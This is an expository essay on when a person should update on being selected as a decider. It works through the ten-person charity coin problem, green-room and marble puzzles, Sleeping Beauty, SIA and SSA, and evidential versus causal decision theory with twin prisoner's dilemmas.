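# Updating on the fact that you are a decision-maker: when it is justified and when it is not

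## The problem: ten people, a coin and two conflicting answers

Updating on the fact that you are a decision-maker means treating your selection as evidence about the world. If many people are asked to decide in one state of the world and few in another, being asked is some evidence for the state with many deciders. Ordinary probability theory supports that inference. But when the deciders all reason alike and their answers combine into one result, each can update, choose as if for everyone, and so help bring about a result that all of them would have rejected before they knew their roles.

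The subject belongs mainly to decision theory and formal epistemology (which uses probability to study belief), and closely related problems arise in game theory and voting theory. Its standard example is small enough to work through by hand.

### The ten-person problem

Ten people want the same thing, which is to get as much money as possible to VillageReach, a health charity that works in Africa. An organiser puts them in separate rooms and tosses a fair coin. On heads the organiser picks one of the ten at random and makes that person a *decider*, meaning someone whose answer enters into the outcome. On tails the organiser makes nine of them deciders and leaves one out. Each person then learns their own status and nobody else's. Every decider says "yea" or "nay", and the organiser donates according to a schedule that all ten know:

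| Answers | Heads (one decider) | Tails (nine deciders) |
|---|---|---|
| All deciders say "yea" | $100 | $1,000 |
| All deciders say "nay" | $700 | $700 |
| Deciders disagree | cannot happen | $0 |

Game theorists call this a common-interest game because all the players want the same result. Nobody has a motive to cheat, so the ten only have to work out which answer serves their shared aim.

Suppose the ten people meet before the toss to agree on an answer. They are then choosing a *policy*, a rule that fixes what a person does in every situation they might face. Here a person has to answer only after hearing "you are a decider", so the obvious policies are to say "yea" on hearing it or to say "nay". The usual way to compare them is by expected value, which is found by multiplying the value of each possible result by its probability and adding the products.

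- Everyone says "yea": 0.5 × $1,000 + 0.5 × $100 = $550
- Everyone says "nay": 0.5 × $700 + 0.5 × $700 = $700

"Nay" is better by $150. Randomising does not help, because nine people who randomise separately will usually disagree. If each decider privately tossed a coin, the expected donation would fall to about $202, and any other rate of randomising would also do worse than always answering "nay".

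A judgement of this kind is *ex ante*, meaning that it uses the prior probabilities, from before anyone has learned their role. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, describe this as asking what the agent would have wanted to commit to at some earlier, possibly hypothetical, time before it faced the decision.

Now the organiser tosses the coin, goes to one of the rooms and tells the person inside, Ruth, that she is a decider. How likely is it that the coin landed tails? The tool for this is Bayes' rule. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) gives it, the probability of a hypothesis in the light of some evidence equals the hypothesis's prior probability, times the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, divided by the overall probability of the evidence. Ruth had a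 9 in 10 chance of becoming a decider on tails and a 1 in 10 chance on heads. Overall her chance was 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5. So:

- Probability of tails, given that Ruth is a decider: (0.5 × 0.9) / 0.5 = 0.9

The same step is quicker in odds. Tails and heads started at 1 to 1, the evidence is nine times as likely on tails as on heads, and the odds become 9 to 1. The 90% is Ruth's *posterior* probability, the one she holds after conditioning on what she has learned. She puts it into the sum that the group did earlier:

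- Everyone says "yea": 0.9 × $1,000 + 0.1 × $100 = $910
- Everyone says "nay": $700

"Yea" is now better by $210, though the payments and Ruth's aims haven't changed. Nor has she learned anything surprising, since she knew she had an even chance of hearing those words and could have worked out at the meeting that they would make her want to change her answer. Any other decider can reason the same way, and if they all act on it, the group says "yea" whichever way the coin lands. Over a thousand rounds, it then raises about $550,000 for the charity when it could have raised $700,000.

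By the same rule, someone who learns that they are not a decider should put 90% on heads. That person values a unanimous "yea" at 0.1 × $1,000 + 0.9 × $100 = $190 and hopes the deciders say "nay". Each of the ten was equally likely to learn that they were a decider or that they were not, and the average of $910 and $190 is $550, the figure from the meeting. The calculations are therefore consistent, but they give conflicting advice because only people who have heard the message that favours "yea" get to answer, and somebody hears it whether the coin lands heads or tails.

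The 90% posterior and this table of payments are not enough to produce the conflict, as a small change to the rules shows. Suppose the ten stay silent and an outsider answers for all of them. The outsider opens a random door and sees whether the person behind it is a decider. If so, the outsider has the same evidence as Ruth, and so the same 90% for tails and expected $910 for "yea". If not, "nay" is clearly right. The policy "yea if I find a decider, nay if I don't" has an ex ante value of 0.5 × $910 + 0.5 × $700 = $805, which beats a flat "nay" by $105, so an outsider who planned ahead would choose to update. Acting on the update is therefore justified in this arrangement, even though the same probability and payments lead the group to the worse answer in the original one.

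### Green rooms and marbles

The ten-person version simplifies an older puzzle. *Anthropical Paradoxes are Paradoxes of Probability Theory* (Ape in the coat, 2023) traces it to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and artificial intelligence, who introduced it on the forum LessWrong in 2009. Instead of a physical coin, Yudkowsky used a "logical" one, the 256th binary digit of pi, whose value is fixed but unknown to you. If the digit is 1 ("heads"), an experimenter makes twenty copies of you, of whom eighteen wake in green rooms and two in red rooms. If it is 0 ("tails"), two wake in green rooms and eighteen in red. You wake in a green room. Twenty copies exist either way, so your existence is no evidence about the digit, but the colour of your room is, and by Bayes' rule the probability of heads is 90%.

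The experimenter then makes an offer to all the copies in green rooms. If every one of them says yes, each copy in a green room gains $1 and each copy in a red room loses $3. You care about all your copies equally. On heads the copies together gain 18 × $1 − 2 × $3 = $12. On tails they gain 2 × $1 and lose 18 × $3, a net loss of $52. From these two totals come two verdicts on saying yes:

- After waking in a green room: 0.9 × $12 − 0.1 × $52 = +$5.60
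- Before the experiment: 0.5 × $12 − 0.5 × $52 = −$20

Decision theorists call such a reversal dynamic inconsistency. A person whose values haven't changed endorses a plan at one time and predictably wants to abandon it later. Yudkowsky pointed out that someone who foresaw the reversal would rather change themselves so that they never made the update. He took this as an argument against ever updating on "anthropic" evidence, meaning evidence about one's own place among observers.

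Copying people makes a probability puzzle suspect, because it raises its own questions about what "I" refers to. A commenter named Psy-Kosh devised a version without copying. Twenty people who understand the rules discuss strategy for as long as they like. One bucket holds eighteen green marbles and two red, another holds two green and eighteen red, and the coin decides which bucket they use. Each person draws one marble without looking and keeps it, which empties the bucket, and nobody sees anyone else's marble. The experimenter makes everyone with a green marble the same offer as in the green rooms, and it goes through only if they all accept.

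A person with a green marble should assign 90% probability to the mostly green bucket, which hardly anyone would dispute in a statistics class. Yet the expected total of the payments is +$5.60 when calculated after the draw and −$20 when calculated before it, as it was with the copies. The conflict therefore cannot be caused by copying or by anything peculiar to consciousness or personal identity.

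Ape in the coat points out that if the inconsistency was a good enough reason to give up updating on anthropic evidence, the marble version makes it an equally good reason to give up Bayesian updating in a much wider class of cases. That would be a lot to give up. A player who sees a green marble and infers that the bucket is probably mostly green is using the same rule as a doctor who works out the probability of a disease from a positive test, and the case for that rule does not depend on what anyone plans to do with the answer. The marble version therefore makes it more plausible that the mistake lies in how the players get from the probability to the choice.

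*SUDT*, a later LessWrong post that sets out a simple formal theory for such problems, takes this view and gives a version of the puzzle with more extreme odds. A million people sit in separate rooms, and a biased coin has a 1 in 1,000 chance of landing heads. On heads, all of them are asked to choose between answers H and T; on tails, only one person, picked at random, is asked. The outcome is good for humanity if the answer matches the coin (on heads, all million must say H) and catastrophic if it doesn't. Before the toss, the best policy is clearly to say T, which succeeds 999 times in 1,000. But each person is a million times likelier to be asked on heads than on tails, so for anyone who is asked, the odds shift from 999 to 1 against heads to about 1,000 to 1 in favour, and H seems almost certain to succeed. If everyone who is asked acts on that, they will cause the catastrophe 999 times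 in 1,000. *SUDT* holds that the update is correct as a matter of belief, and that the mistake is using the updated probability to calculate expected value.

The ten-person version came after the marble version and uses a coin and round numbers. LessWrong readers were arguing over it by 22 December 2010, the date of a comment linked under another post there, *Counterfactual Mugging*.

### Causal and evidential choice

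Ruth's figure of $910 assumes that the other eight deciders will answer as she does, since on tails the charity gets $1,000 only if all nine say "yea". That is a fair prediction if the ten people think in much the same way and have the same information. Their choices are then *linked decisions*, meaning that they come out alike, or tend to, because the deciders reason alike. Two schools of decision theory disagree about how Ruth may use this link when she chooses.

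*Evidential decision theory* recommends the act that you would be most pleased to learn you had performed. It uses the probability of each result given the act, so it takes into account everything the act is evidence for, including other people's choices. *Causal decision theory* considers only what the act would bring about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* illustrates the difference with a Prisoner's Dilemma between psychological twins. Two people in separate cells, who know that they think alike, each choose whether to cooperate. Both do better if both cooperate than if neither does, but each does better by not cooperating, whatever the other does. An evidential chooser cooperates, because cooperating is strong evidence that the twin cooperates too. A causal chooser does not cooperate, because the choice has no effect on what the twin does.

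Ruth's calculation is evidential. She compares the outcome if all the deciders say "yea" with the outcome if they all say "nay", as though her own answer determined which of the two would happen. If she reasoned causally, she would have to hold the other answers fixed, and she could not work out the value of saying "yea" without first estimating what the others will say. On tails, if the other eight deciders say "yea", her "yea" secures a $1,000 donation, but if they say "nay", it reduces the donation from $700 to nothing.

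Newcomb's problem can give the impression that one of these theories always follows the ex ante plan and the other always departs from it. As Cooper and colleagues present the problem, an agent sees a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque box containing either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take the opaque box alone or take both. A powerful predictor has already put the million in the opaque box if it predicted that the agent would take only that box, and has left it empty otherwise. An evidential chooser takes one box, expecting $1,000,000 rather than $1,000. A causal chooser takes both, because the contents are already settled and the second box adds $1,000 either way. Anyone who could commit in advance would commit to taking one box, so in this case the evidential chooser follows the ex ante plan and the causal chooser departs from it.

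In the ten-person problem, Ruth departs from the plan because she combines evidential reasoning with the update. The problem has linked choices, as Newcomb's problem does, but it also gives the decider information about how many people are choosing. Preferring evidential to causal reasoning, or the reverse, therefore doesn't settle the problem unless one also says what the decider should believe.

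It is also not enough to choose "nay" because the group would have agreed to it. That may well be the right answer, but it doesn't explain which step in Ruth's reasoning went wrong, and each step looks reasonable on its own. She has to ask whether learning "I am a decider" really raises the probability of tails from 50% to 90%, given that somebody was bound to be told this. She also has to ask how the decisions are linked, since the other nine people might be near-copies of her or strangers who have never thought about such puzzles. She has to ask what her answer affects, because she has credited it with the whole $1,000, though it takes nine people to produce that sum, and she may have counted the number of deciders twice, once in the probability and again in the money. Finally, she needs a method of choosing that keeps her beliefs, the link between the decisions and the payoff consistent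 with one another, so that her choice in the room matches what she would plan at the meeting.

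## Working out what being a decider tells you

Ruth can work out what to believe about the coin before she considers the money or how anyone else will answer. She needs to know how the organiser picks deciders and how likely that method was to pick her on heads and on tails. In the ten-person problem the organiser picks at random, so she could easily have been left out. Her 90% confidence in tails comes entirely from being nine times as likely to be picked on tails as on heads.

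The number of deciders matters only because it changes Ruth's chance of being one of them, and under a different method of selection it can leave her chance unchanged. Suppose the organiser always makes Ruth a decider and, on tails, draws the other eight at random. There is still one decider on heads and nine on tails, but Ruth now hears "you are a decider" however the coin lands, so she should stay at 50%. Anyone else who hears it can be certain of tails, because on heads Ruth is the only decider. If Ruth doesn't know which method the organiser uses, she has to average over them. If she considers the two methods equally likely, her chance of selection was 0.55 on heads and 0.95 on tails, so her probability for tails should be 0.95 / 1.50, or about 63%.

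### A check by counting

Imagine 1,000 runs of the original ten-person problem, half of them heads and half tails. The organiser delivers 10,000 messages:

| Message | In heads runs | In tails runs | Share in tails runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| "You are a decider" | 500 | 4,500 | 90% |
| "You are not a decider" | 4,500 | 500 | 10% |

Of the 5,000 people who hear that they are deciders, 4,500 are in tails runs. Ruth herself is a decider in about 50 heads runs and 450 tails runs. The proportion is therefore the same here whether one counts people or the runs in which a particular person is a decider.

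Before the toss, Ruth had an even chance of hearing either message, so the average of her possible later probabilities was 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 10% = 50%, which is where she started. Bayesians call this conservation of expected evidence. Your present probability has to equal the average of the probabilities you might hold after looking, each weighted by how likely you are to end up holding it. So a message can raise your probability only if some other message could have lowered it. When the organiser always starts with Ruth, she can receive only one message, so it can't change her probability.

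### "Ruth is a decider" and "someone is a decider"

Someone is certain to be a decider whether the coin lands heads or tails, so learning that someone is a decider doesn't change the probability of either. The forum writer dadadarren draws the same contrast for the marble version in *The Perspective-based Explanation to the Reflective Inconsistency Paradox*. An outsider who hears that some unspecified player holds a green marble stays at 50%, while a player who draws one goes to 90%.

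Ruth's evidence is stronger because it concerns a particular person who might not have been a decider. The person updating on it doesn't have to be Ruth. If an assistant asks the organiser, "Is Ruth a decider?" and hears yes, the assistant should also go to 90%, for the same reason.

But suppose the assistant instead asks, "Can you name one of the deciders?" and the organiser picks a name at random from the list and answers "Ruth". On heads, the chance of that answer was 1/10. On tails, Ruth had a 9/10 chance of being on the list and then a 1/9 chance of being picked, so the chance was also 1/10. The assistant should therefore stay at 50%, even though both conversations reveal that Ruth is a decider. How strongly a fact counts as evidence depends on how you learned it, and most of the arguments below are about cases that don't specify this.

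Ruth would put her evidence as "I am a decider". "I" is an indexical, a word like "here" or "now" whose reference depends on who uses it, where and when. Philosophers call beliefs of this sort self-locating beliefs, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Locating Beliefs* (2022) defines as beliefs about one's own position in the world, as opposed to beliefs about how the world is in itself. In Ruth's case the indexical adds nothing to her evidence, because she knows who she is and can replace "I" with her own name.

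Adlam (2024), in *Against Self-Location*, calls uncertainty like Ruth's superficially self-locating. Adlam's example is someone who wakes without an alarm and wonders what time it is. The question is phrased as one about the sleeper's location in time, but an outsider could ask the same thing by asking how long the person slept, and facts about human sleep bear on the answer. For an example of pure self-locating uncertainty, suppose an experimenter makes two identical copies of a woman, destroys the original, and dyes one copy's hair blue and the other's green. Before looking in a mirror, each copy may wonder which one she is. Everything an outsider could describe is already fixed, and no physical process put her in one body or the other. If one of the dyes made the eyes sting, the uncertainty would be only superficially self-locating, since anyone could then ask what colour hair the copy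 with sore eyes has.

### Sleeping Beauty

Two volunteers go to sleep in a laboratory, and an experimenter tosses a fair coin. On heads the experimenter wakes one of them, chosen at random. On tails the experimenter wakes both, in separate rooms. Each volunteer has a 1/2 chance of waking on heads and is certain to wake on tails, so for a volunteer who wakes, the probability of heads falls from 1/2 to 1/3. This is Ruth's problem with smaller numbers, and it is no more controversial.

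The Sleeping Beauty problem replaces the two volunteers with one woman and two days. Beauty goes to sleep on Sunday, knowing the rules. If the coin lands heads, the experimenter wakes her on Monday only. If it lands tails, the experimenter wakes her on Monday, gives her a drug that erases her memory of waking, and wakes her again on Tuesday. When she wakes, she can't tell which day it is. How probable should she think heads is?

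According to the mathematician Barlow, Adam Elga described the problem in the journal *Analysis*, Robert Stalnaker gave it its name, and Arnold Zuboff had an earlier version. An almost identical example appears in a paper on the "absentminded driver", another decision puzzle about forgetting. The two usual answers are 1/2 and 1/3, and philosophers call their supporters halfers and thirders.

Halfers argue that Beauty was going to wake at least once whatever happened, so waking gives her no evidence about the coin. *Foundational puzzles on quantum universality* (2026) sets out Elga's argument for 1/3. When Beauty wakes, she is in one of three situations: heads and Monday, tails and Monday, or tails and Tuesday. She cannot tell the two tails situations apart, so by a principle of indifference she should think them equally likely. Now suppose the experimenter tells her that it is Monday. The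 coin could just as well be tossed on Monday night, after she has been awake, and she should give a fair coin that has not yet been tossed a 1/2 chance of landing heads. Heads and Monday is therefore as likely as tails and Monday, so all three situations are equally likely and heads gets 1/3.

Counting doesn't settle the matter for Beauty as it did for Ruth. In 1,000 runs, Beauty wakes 500 times on heads and 1,000 times on tails, so a third of her awakenings are in heads runs. But she wakes in all 1,000 runs, and half of those are heads runs. The two ways of counting gave the same answer for Ruth, who heard the message at most once in any run, but they give different answers for Beauty because she can wake twice.

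### Three rules for updating

Philosophers have proposed general rules for cases like Beauty's. Let P(w) be the prior probability of a possible world w. Let N(w) be the number of observers in w who have exactly your evidence, counting each of Beauty's awakenings as a separate observer. Let R(w) be the number of observers in w who are in your *reference class*, the group from which you regard yourself as a random draw. Each rule gives every world a weight, and a world's updated probability is its weight divided by the total weight of all worlds.

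- Self-indication assumption (SIA): P(w) × N(w)
- Self-sampling assumption (SSA): P(w) × N(w) / R(w)
- Minimal-reference-class update: P(w) if N(w) is at least 1, and 0 otherwise

The minimal-reference-class update is SSA with the reference class narrowed to the people with exactly your evidence. N(w) and R(w) are then equal and cancel, so the remaining worlds keep their prior proportions.

The table below applies the rules to Beauty and to the green rooms. In the green-room case, eighteen of your twenty copies are in green rooms if the coin lands heads, and two are if it lands tails. The reference class for SSA is all the awakenings in Beauty's experiment and all twenty copies in the green-room case.

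| Probability of heads | SIA | SSA | Minimal reference class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beauty, on waking | 0.5 × 1 against 0.5 × 2, so 1/3 | 0.5 × 1/1 against 0.5 × 2/2, so 1/2 | 0.5 against 0.5, so 1/2 |
| Beauty, after learning that it is Monday | 0.5 × 1 against 0.5 × 1, so 1/2 | 0.5 × 1/1 against 0.5 × 1/2, so 2/3 | 0.5 against 0.5, so 1/2 |
| You, in a green room | 0.5 × 18 against 0.5 × 2, so 90% | 0.5 × 18/20 against 0.5 × 2/20, so 90% | 0.5 against 0.5, so 50% |

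Work on repeated decisions uses different names for two of these rules. Cooper and colleagues define *generalised thirding*, which is SIA in another form. The probability of being at a given decision point is the expected number of times you are there, divided by the expected number of times you are at any decision point. Beauty expects half an awakening in each of Elga's three situations and 1.5 awakenings in total, so each situation gets 1/3. The counterpart of the minimal-reference-class update is *generalised double halving*, named for Beauty's assigning 1/2 to heads both on waking and after learning that it is Monday. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2023) pairs thirding with causal decision theory and double halving with evidential decision theory, though that pairing concerns choice rather than belief.

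SSA does badly in the middle row. When Beauty learns that it is Monday, she has to assign heads a probability of 2/3, even if the coin has not been tossed yet. SSA's answers also depend heavily on the reference class, which the description of the experiment does not settle. If Beauty includes a hundred ordinary mornings from the rest of her life, the weights on waking become 0.5 × 1/101 for heads and 0.5 × 2/102 for tails, and her probability of heads drops from 50% to about 34%.

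Stuart Armstrong found a stranger consequence of SSA in *Paradoxes in all anthropic probabilities*. Suppose heads creates one copy of you and tails creates ten, and you know that you are the last one made. SSA gives odds of 10 to 1 for heads. You also have a lever that will create 99 more copies if the coin landed heads and do nothing if it landed tails. Once you pull it, you are one of a hundred on heads and one of ten on tails, so the odds become 10 to 1 for tails, even though you know the coin was tossed before you pulled the lever.

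The choice of reference class is not a problem for SIA, since widening the class doesn't change its results. SIA troubles people because it so strongly favours worlds with many observers. Suppose physicists are evenly divided between two theories, one of which implies a trillion times as many observers as the other. A philosopher who applies SIA can conclude, without any experimental evidence, that the theory with more observers is a trillion times more likely.

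SIA probabilities can also change in a direction you can predict. In another of Armstrong's cases, an experimenter tosses a coin and duplicates you immediately if it lands tails, or after a minute if it lands heads. During that minute SIA gives odds of 2 to 1 for tails, and everyone knows that the odds will return to even when it ends. One commenter defended SIA by pointing out that duplication destroys information, because you knew beforehand that you were the original and afterwards neither copy knows whether it is. A predictable change in probability is less surprising when you know you are about to lose information.

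The problem with the minimal-reference-class update is the phrase "exactly your evidence". In the ten-person problem, the update agrees with the other rules. Ruth knows that she is Ruth, so she keeps only the worlds in which Ruth in particular is a decider. These have prior probabilities of 0.05 on heads and 0.45 on tails, which gives 90% for tails. In the green rooms, the rule gives 50% because the copies are indistinguishable and some copy sees green either way. But if every copy rolls a ten-sided die and you roll a seven, your probability for heads rises to about 82%, because the chance that at least one copy in a green room rolls a seven is about 85% if there are eighteen of them and 19% if there are two. With a thousand-sided die, it rises to just under 90%. Any other roll would have raised it equally, so you could have predicted the increase before you rolled. Real copies would have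 slightly different experiences within seconds, such as hearing a creak or feeling an itch, so the 50% holds only for copies whose experiences match perfectly.

### The dispute over copies and repeated awakenings

None of these difficulties affects Ruth's 90%. Every view below accepts it, because she is an identifiable person whom a random draw might not have picked. The views disagree about cases where there was no random draw, or where the person was bound to have the experience in question.

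Ape in the coat argues in *No, You Don't Need Self-Locating Evidence* that these are ordinary probability problems, and that the general rules go wrong by assuming a selection that never took place. On this view, probability theory describes uncertainty about which of many possible trials you are in, so an event has to be true or false of a whole trial. "The coin landed heads" meets this condition, and since Beauty wakes in every trial, her probability for heads should stay at 1/2. "Today is Monday" doesn't meet it, because in a tails trial it is true at one awakening and false at the next. If the experimenter instead woke Beauty only on Monday after heads and only on Tuesday after tails, "today is Monday" would be an event with probability 1/2. A reader replied that Beauty can still ask herself whether it is Monday, and that there is a definite answer each time she asks. Ruling out the question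 leaves her unable to assign a probability to something she is plainly uncertain about.

The computer scientist Vincent Conitzer devised a harder test for halfers. Beauty now always wakes on both days, and each day she sees the result of a separate coin toss, with her memory erased in between. If she wakes and sees heads, most people say the probability that the two coins match is 1/2, because today's coin is no evidence about the other one. But if she merely rules out the trials in which no coin landed heads, three equally likely trials remain (both heads, heads then tails, tails then heads), and the probability is 1/3. It would also be 1/3 if she saw tails. So if she reasons this way, she knows before she looks that her probability will fall from 1/2 to 1/3, and that it will return to 1/2 when the experimenter tells her what day it is.

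Ape in the coat accepts the 1/3 and compares it to a textbook puzzle. If a parent of two children has at least one boy, the probability that both are boys is 1/3, and learning that the *elder* child is a boy raises it to 1/2. That is correct, but the 1/3 depends on how you learned that there was a boy. If you meet one of the two children at random and it is a boy, the probability that both are boys is 1/2 from the start. Halfers treat Beauty's glimpse of the coin as a yes to the question "did either coin land heads?", while thirders treat it as seeing one of the two coins at random. The set-up doesn't determine which reading is right, because no process selected today from the two days.

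Burock (2025), in *The Anthropocentric Bias of Anthropic Reasoning*, reaches a similar position from statistics, where the bias behind SIA has long been familiar. Suppose the gaps between buses are 8 or 16 minutes, equally often, and you turn up at a random moment. You are twice as likely to arrive during a long gap as during a short one, so your average wait is 6 minutes 40 seconds, not the 6 minutes you would get by halving the average gap. Statisticians correct for this by weighting each gap by its length, just as SIA weights each world by its number of observers.

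Burock argues that the correction suits some sampling procedures and not others. Suppose one box holds a single marble and another holds a hundred. If someone mixes all 101 marbles and draws one, it almost certainly came from the box of a hundred. If someone instead picks a box by coin toss and shows you a marble from it, the chance that it came from the box of a hundred is 50%, because you were going to see a marble either way. Burock holds that choosing between two theories of the universe is like the second procedure, because only one universe exists and you were bound to find yourself in it.

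Burock expects defenders of SIA to object that your existence is evidence about which universe is actual, and replies that the actual universe is already settled. That reply seems inadequate, since Ruth's coin had also landed before the organiser spoke to her, and she was still right to update. Burock's argument therefore has to depend on the claim that you were bound to exist. This is hard to deny for Beauty, because the same woman wakes whether the coin lands heads or tails. It is much less clear for someone whom an experimenter creates, since the experimenter guaranteed only that *somebody* would exist.

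dadadarren goes further and denies that there is any probability to find in such cases. dadadarren (2022), in *The First-Person Perspective Is Not A Random Sample*, argues against treating "I" or "now" as a draw from a group, partly on the grounds that the supposed probabilities have no long-run average frequency and are no use in making decisions. On this view the first-person perspective is a starting point that nothing explains further, so Beauty can assign no number to "this is the first awakening", and SIA and SSA both answer a question that has no answer. The 90% for a green marble survives, because an actual draw gave each player a marble and the player can take who they are as given.

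Adlam is more permissive. On this view, when uncertainty is purely self-locating, any probabilities that add up correctly are rational. The evidence may fix how likely each possible world is, but how you divide that probability among the people you might be in it is up to you. For Beauty, Adlam favours double halving. Adlam doubts that reason requires the principle of indifference that Elga used, since such principles give different results depending on how one divides up the possibilities. A thirder can answer that Elga had only two awakenings to divide between, and that they were alike in every respect Beauty could notice.

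Armstrong once concluded from the paradoxes that anthropic probability was not a coherent idea. In *Anthropic probabilities* (2019), he takes the milder view that there are several such probabilities, each correctly answering a different question. Suppose either a small universe with one copy of you or a large universe with many is created, with equal probability, and this is repeated many times. The proportion of all your copies that live in large universes is the SIA figure. Among universes containing a version of you, the proportion that are large is 1/2, the SSA figure. If you count only universes containing an *exact* copy of you, the proportion changes with how much random detail you have observed, as it did with the dice.

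In 1,000 runs of the green-room experiment, about 10,000 copies wake in green rooms, and 9,000 of them are in heads runs. At least one copy wakes in a green room in every run, and 500 of the runs are heads. A copy who says 90% and one who says 50% can agree on all of these numbers and differ only over whether to count copies or runs. Armstrong holds that the relevant count depends on the decision at hand, which is less satisfying to anyone who wants to know which figure a copy should believe apart from any decision.

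## Judging whether the other deciders' choices move with yours

Ruth can be 90% sure that eight other people are answering as well, but that leaves open what they will say. Her figure of $910 for "yea" assumed that all of them would give the same answer as she does. A sceptic could object that the ten people sit in separate rooms and can't communicate, so their decisions must be independent. Whether that is right depends on what "independent" means, since people use the word for at least three relations between decisions:

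- *Causal independence*: nothing that one person does affects what another does.
- *Probabilistic independence*: learning what one person chose would not change the probability of what another chose.
- *Separate draws from a shared policy*: everyone follows the same policy, and if the policy involves chance, each person makes their own random draw.

The separate rooms guarantee only causal independence. A bent coin shows how the three kinds of independence differ. Suppose it lands on one side 90% of the time, you don't know which side, and you toss it twice. The first toss has no effect on the second, and each is a separate draw from the same coin. But if the first toss lands heads, the coin is probably bent towards heads, and the chance of heads on the second toss rises from 50% to 82% (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). If you had known from the start which way the coin was bent, the first toss would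 not have changed your estimate for the second.

Exact copies of a person are like tosses of that coin. They can't affect one another, and if they randomise, each makes a separate draw. But one copy's answer is evidence about the policy they share, and so about the other's answer. If the policy involves no chance, the evidence is conclusive. Armstrong (2017), in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, notes that copies who randomise will both choose the same probability, even though their draws may differ. Cooper and colleagues also distinguish policies from draws in their formal model, where the agent's policy fixes the policies of everything that depends on it (not always as exact copies) and each action is then a separate draw.

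The distinction affects what Ruth can infer from her own answer. Suppose she already knew that every decider, herself included, would say "yea" with probability 0.9. If she then said "nay", that would be due to chance, and it would give her no reason to expect "nay" from the others. But while she is still deciding, she doesn't know what she will conclude, so her conclusion is evidence about what other people will conclude by the same reasoning.

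### The twin prisoner's dilemma

The usual test case for this kind of inference is the prisoner's dilemma between twins, which Cooper and colleagues trace to work by Steven Brams and David Lewis in the 1970s. In their own version the police have caught Dorothea and her identical twin Theodora robbing a bank. Each can cooperate with her twin by refusing to testify, or defect by testifying against her. Each cares only about her own sentence. Leaving out a complication about memory loss, Dorothea's payoffs are as follows, and Theodora's mirror them:

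| Dorothea's choice | Theodora cooperates | Theodora defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3 | 0 |
| Defect | 5 | 2 |

Suppose Theodora is an exact copy of Dorothea, both have the same information, and nothing in their reasoning depends on chance. Then they are certain to make the same choice. The payoffs of 5 and 0 require them to choose differently, so neither can occur. Dorothea will get 3 if she cooperates and 2 if she defects, so she should cooperate. This argument doesn't require any signal between the cells. Similarly, if two calculators of the same design work out the same sum, anyone who reads one display knows what is on the other, even though neither calculator affects the other.

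A causal decision theorist replies that Theodora's choice is already fixed, or at least that nothing Dorothea does will change it. If Theodora cooperates, Dorothea gets 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If Theodora defects, Dorothea gets 2 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defecting is better by 2 either way. A friend who could see Theodora's choice and wanted the best for Dorothea would advise her to defect whatever that choice was. Dorothea's cooperating would be evidence that Theodora cooperates too, but it wouldn't cause her to, and Lewis dismissed choosing for that kind of reason as managing the news. Twins who cooperate do end up better off than twins who defect, but on the causal view that is because each has a partner who cooperates, which she didn't cause.

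The imaginary friend supports this argument less than it seems to, because if the friend told Dorothea what Theodora was doing, Dorothea would know something Theodora didn't, and the two would no longer be certain to choose alike. The advice is good for someone who can see into the other cell, which Dorothea can't do.

A causal chooser also compares values that can differ from the payoffs she should expect. Suppose Dorothea starts out thinking it 10% likely that Theodora will cooperate. Holding that probability fixed, she values cooperating at 0.1 × 3 = 0.3 and defecting at 0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.3. But she knows that if she cooperates she will get 3, so 0.3 is not what she should expect from cooperating. A causal theorist can answer that 0.3 measures what cooperating would bring about given how things probably stand, that it is not a forecast of her payoff, and that anything else the act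 reveals is irrelevant. The two sides therefore agree about every probability and disagree about which of them should guide action. Exact copies are the hardest case for the causal side, because half of the outcomes in its calculation, those in which the copies choose differently, are impossible.

Few people have exact copies, and the argument for cooperating weakens as the resemblance does. If Theodora matches Dorothea's choice with probability *c*, whatever that choice is, an evidential chooser values cooperating at 3*c* and defecting at 5 − 3*c*. Cooperating therefore has the higher value only if *c* is above 5/6, about 83%. In one variant that Cooper and colleagues describe, Theodora thinks like her sister but is less decisive. She cooperates with probability 5/6 if Dorothea is certain to cooperate and 1/6 if Dorothea is certain to defect, so these two options are worth the same to Dorothea.

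### Beliefs about linkage that make themselves true

Whether two people's choices are linked can depend on what they believe about the link. Armstrong defines a *linking* as a restriction on the combinations of choices that two agents could reach, such as "we will choose alike" or "we will choose oppositely". If both twins believe that they will choose alike, each expects 3 from cooperating and 2 from defecting, so both cooperate and the belief turns out to be true. If both believe that they will choose oppositely, each expects 0 from cooperating and 5 from defecting, so both defect and the belief turns out to be false. Armstrong calls a linking *self-confirming* if two agents who both believe it will choose in a way that makes it true.

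Armstrong points out that causal decision theory can also be described in this way. If each twin assumes that the other will maximise her own payoff as if the two decisions were independent, both defect, and each has predicted the other correctly. Twins who assume agreement also predict each other correctly, so assuming independence is no more realistic than assuming agreement. The twins who assume agreement get 3 each, while those who assume independence get 2. A causal theorist can still object that a correct prediction is not a reason to cooperate, because if Dorothea is right that Theodora will cooperate, Dorothea would get 5 by defecting.

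Both deciders also have to hold the belief. If Dorothea assumes that their choices will agree and Theodora assumes that they are independent, Dorothea cooperates, Theodora defects, and Dorothea gets nothing. Armstrong accepts that it would be foolish in a case like this to cooperate with a causal decision theorist, who would not cooperate in return.

People who are not identical can sometimes rely on making the same choice in some of the situations they might face. In Armstrong's example, Sleeping Beauty may buy a coupon each time she wakes, and the coupon pays £1 if the coin landed tails. Any profit goes to a cause that all her awakenings share. She wakes twice on tails and once on heads, so if she buys every time, the cause gains on average as long as the price is below about 67p. The awakenings are no longer identical if each has a separate 50% chance of finding the coupon's colour attractive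 and valuing it at 5p more. Below 67p she will buy whether or not she likes the colour, and above 72p she will refuse either way, so she can safely assume that her awakenings will agree. Between those prices, assuming agreement could lead her to buy when she likes the colour and refuse when she doesn't, which would make the assumption false.

Ruth can likewise be more confident that the others will give the same answer as her when the case for it is overwhelming than when the case is finely balanced and a small difference in temperament could change someone's answer.

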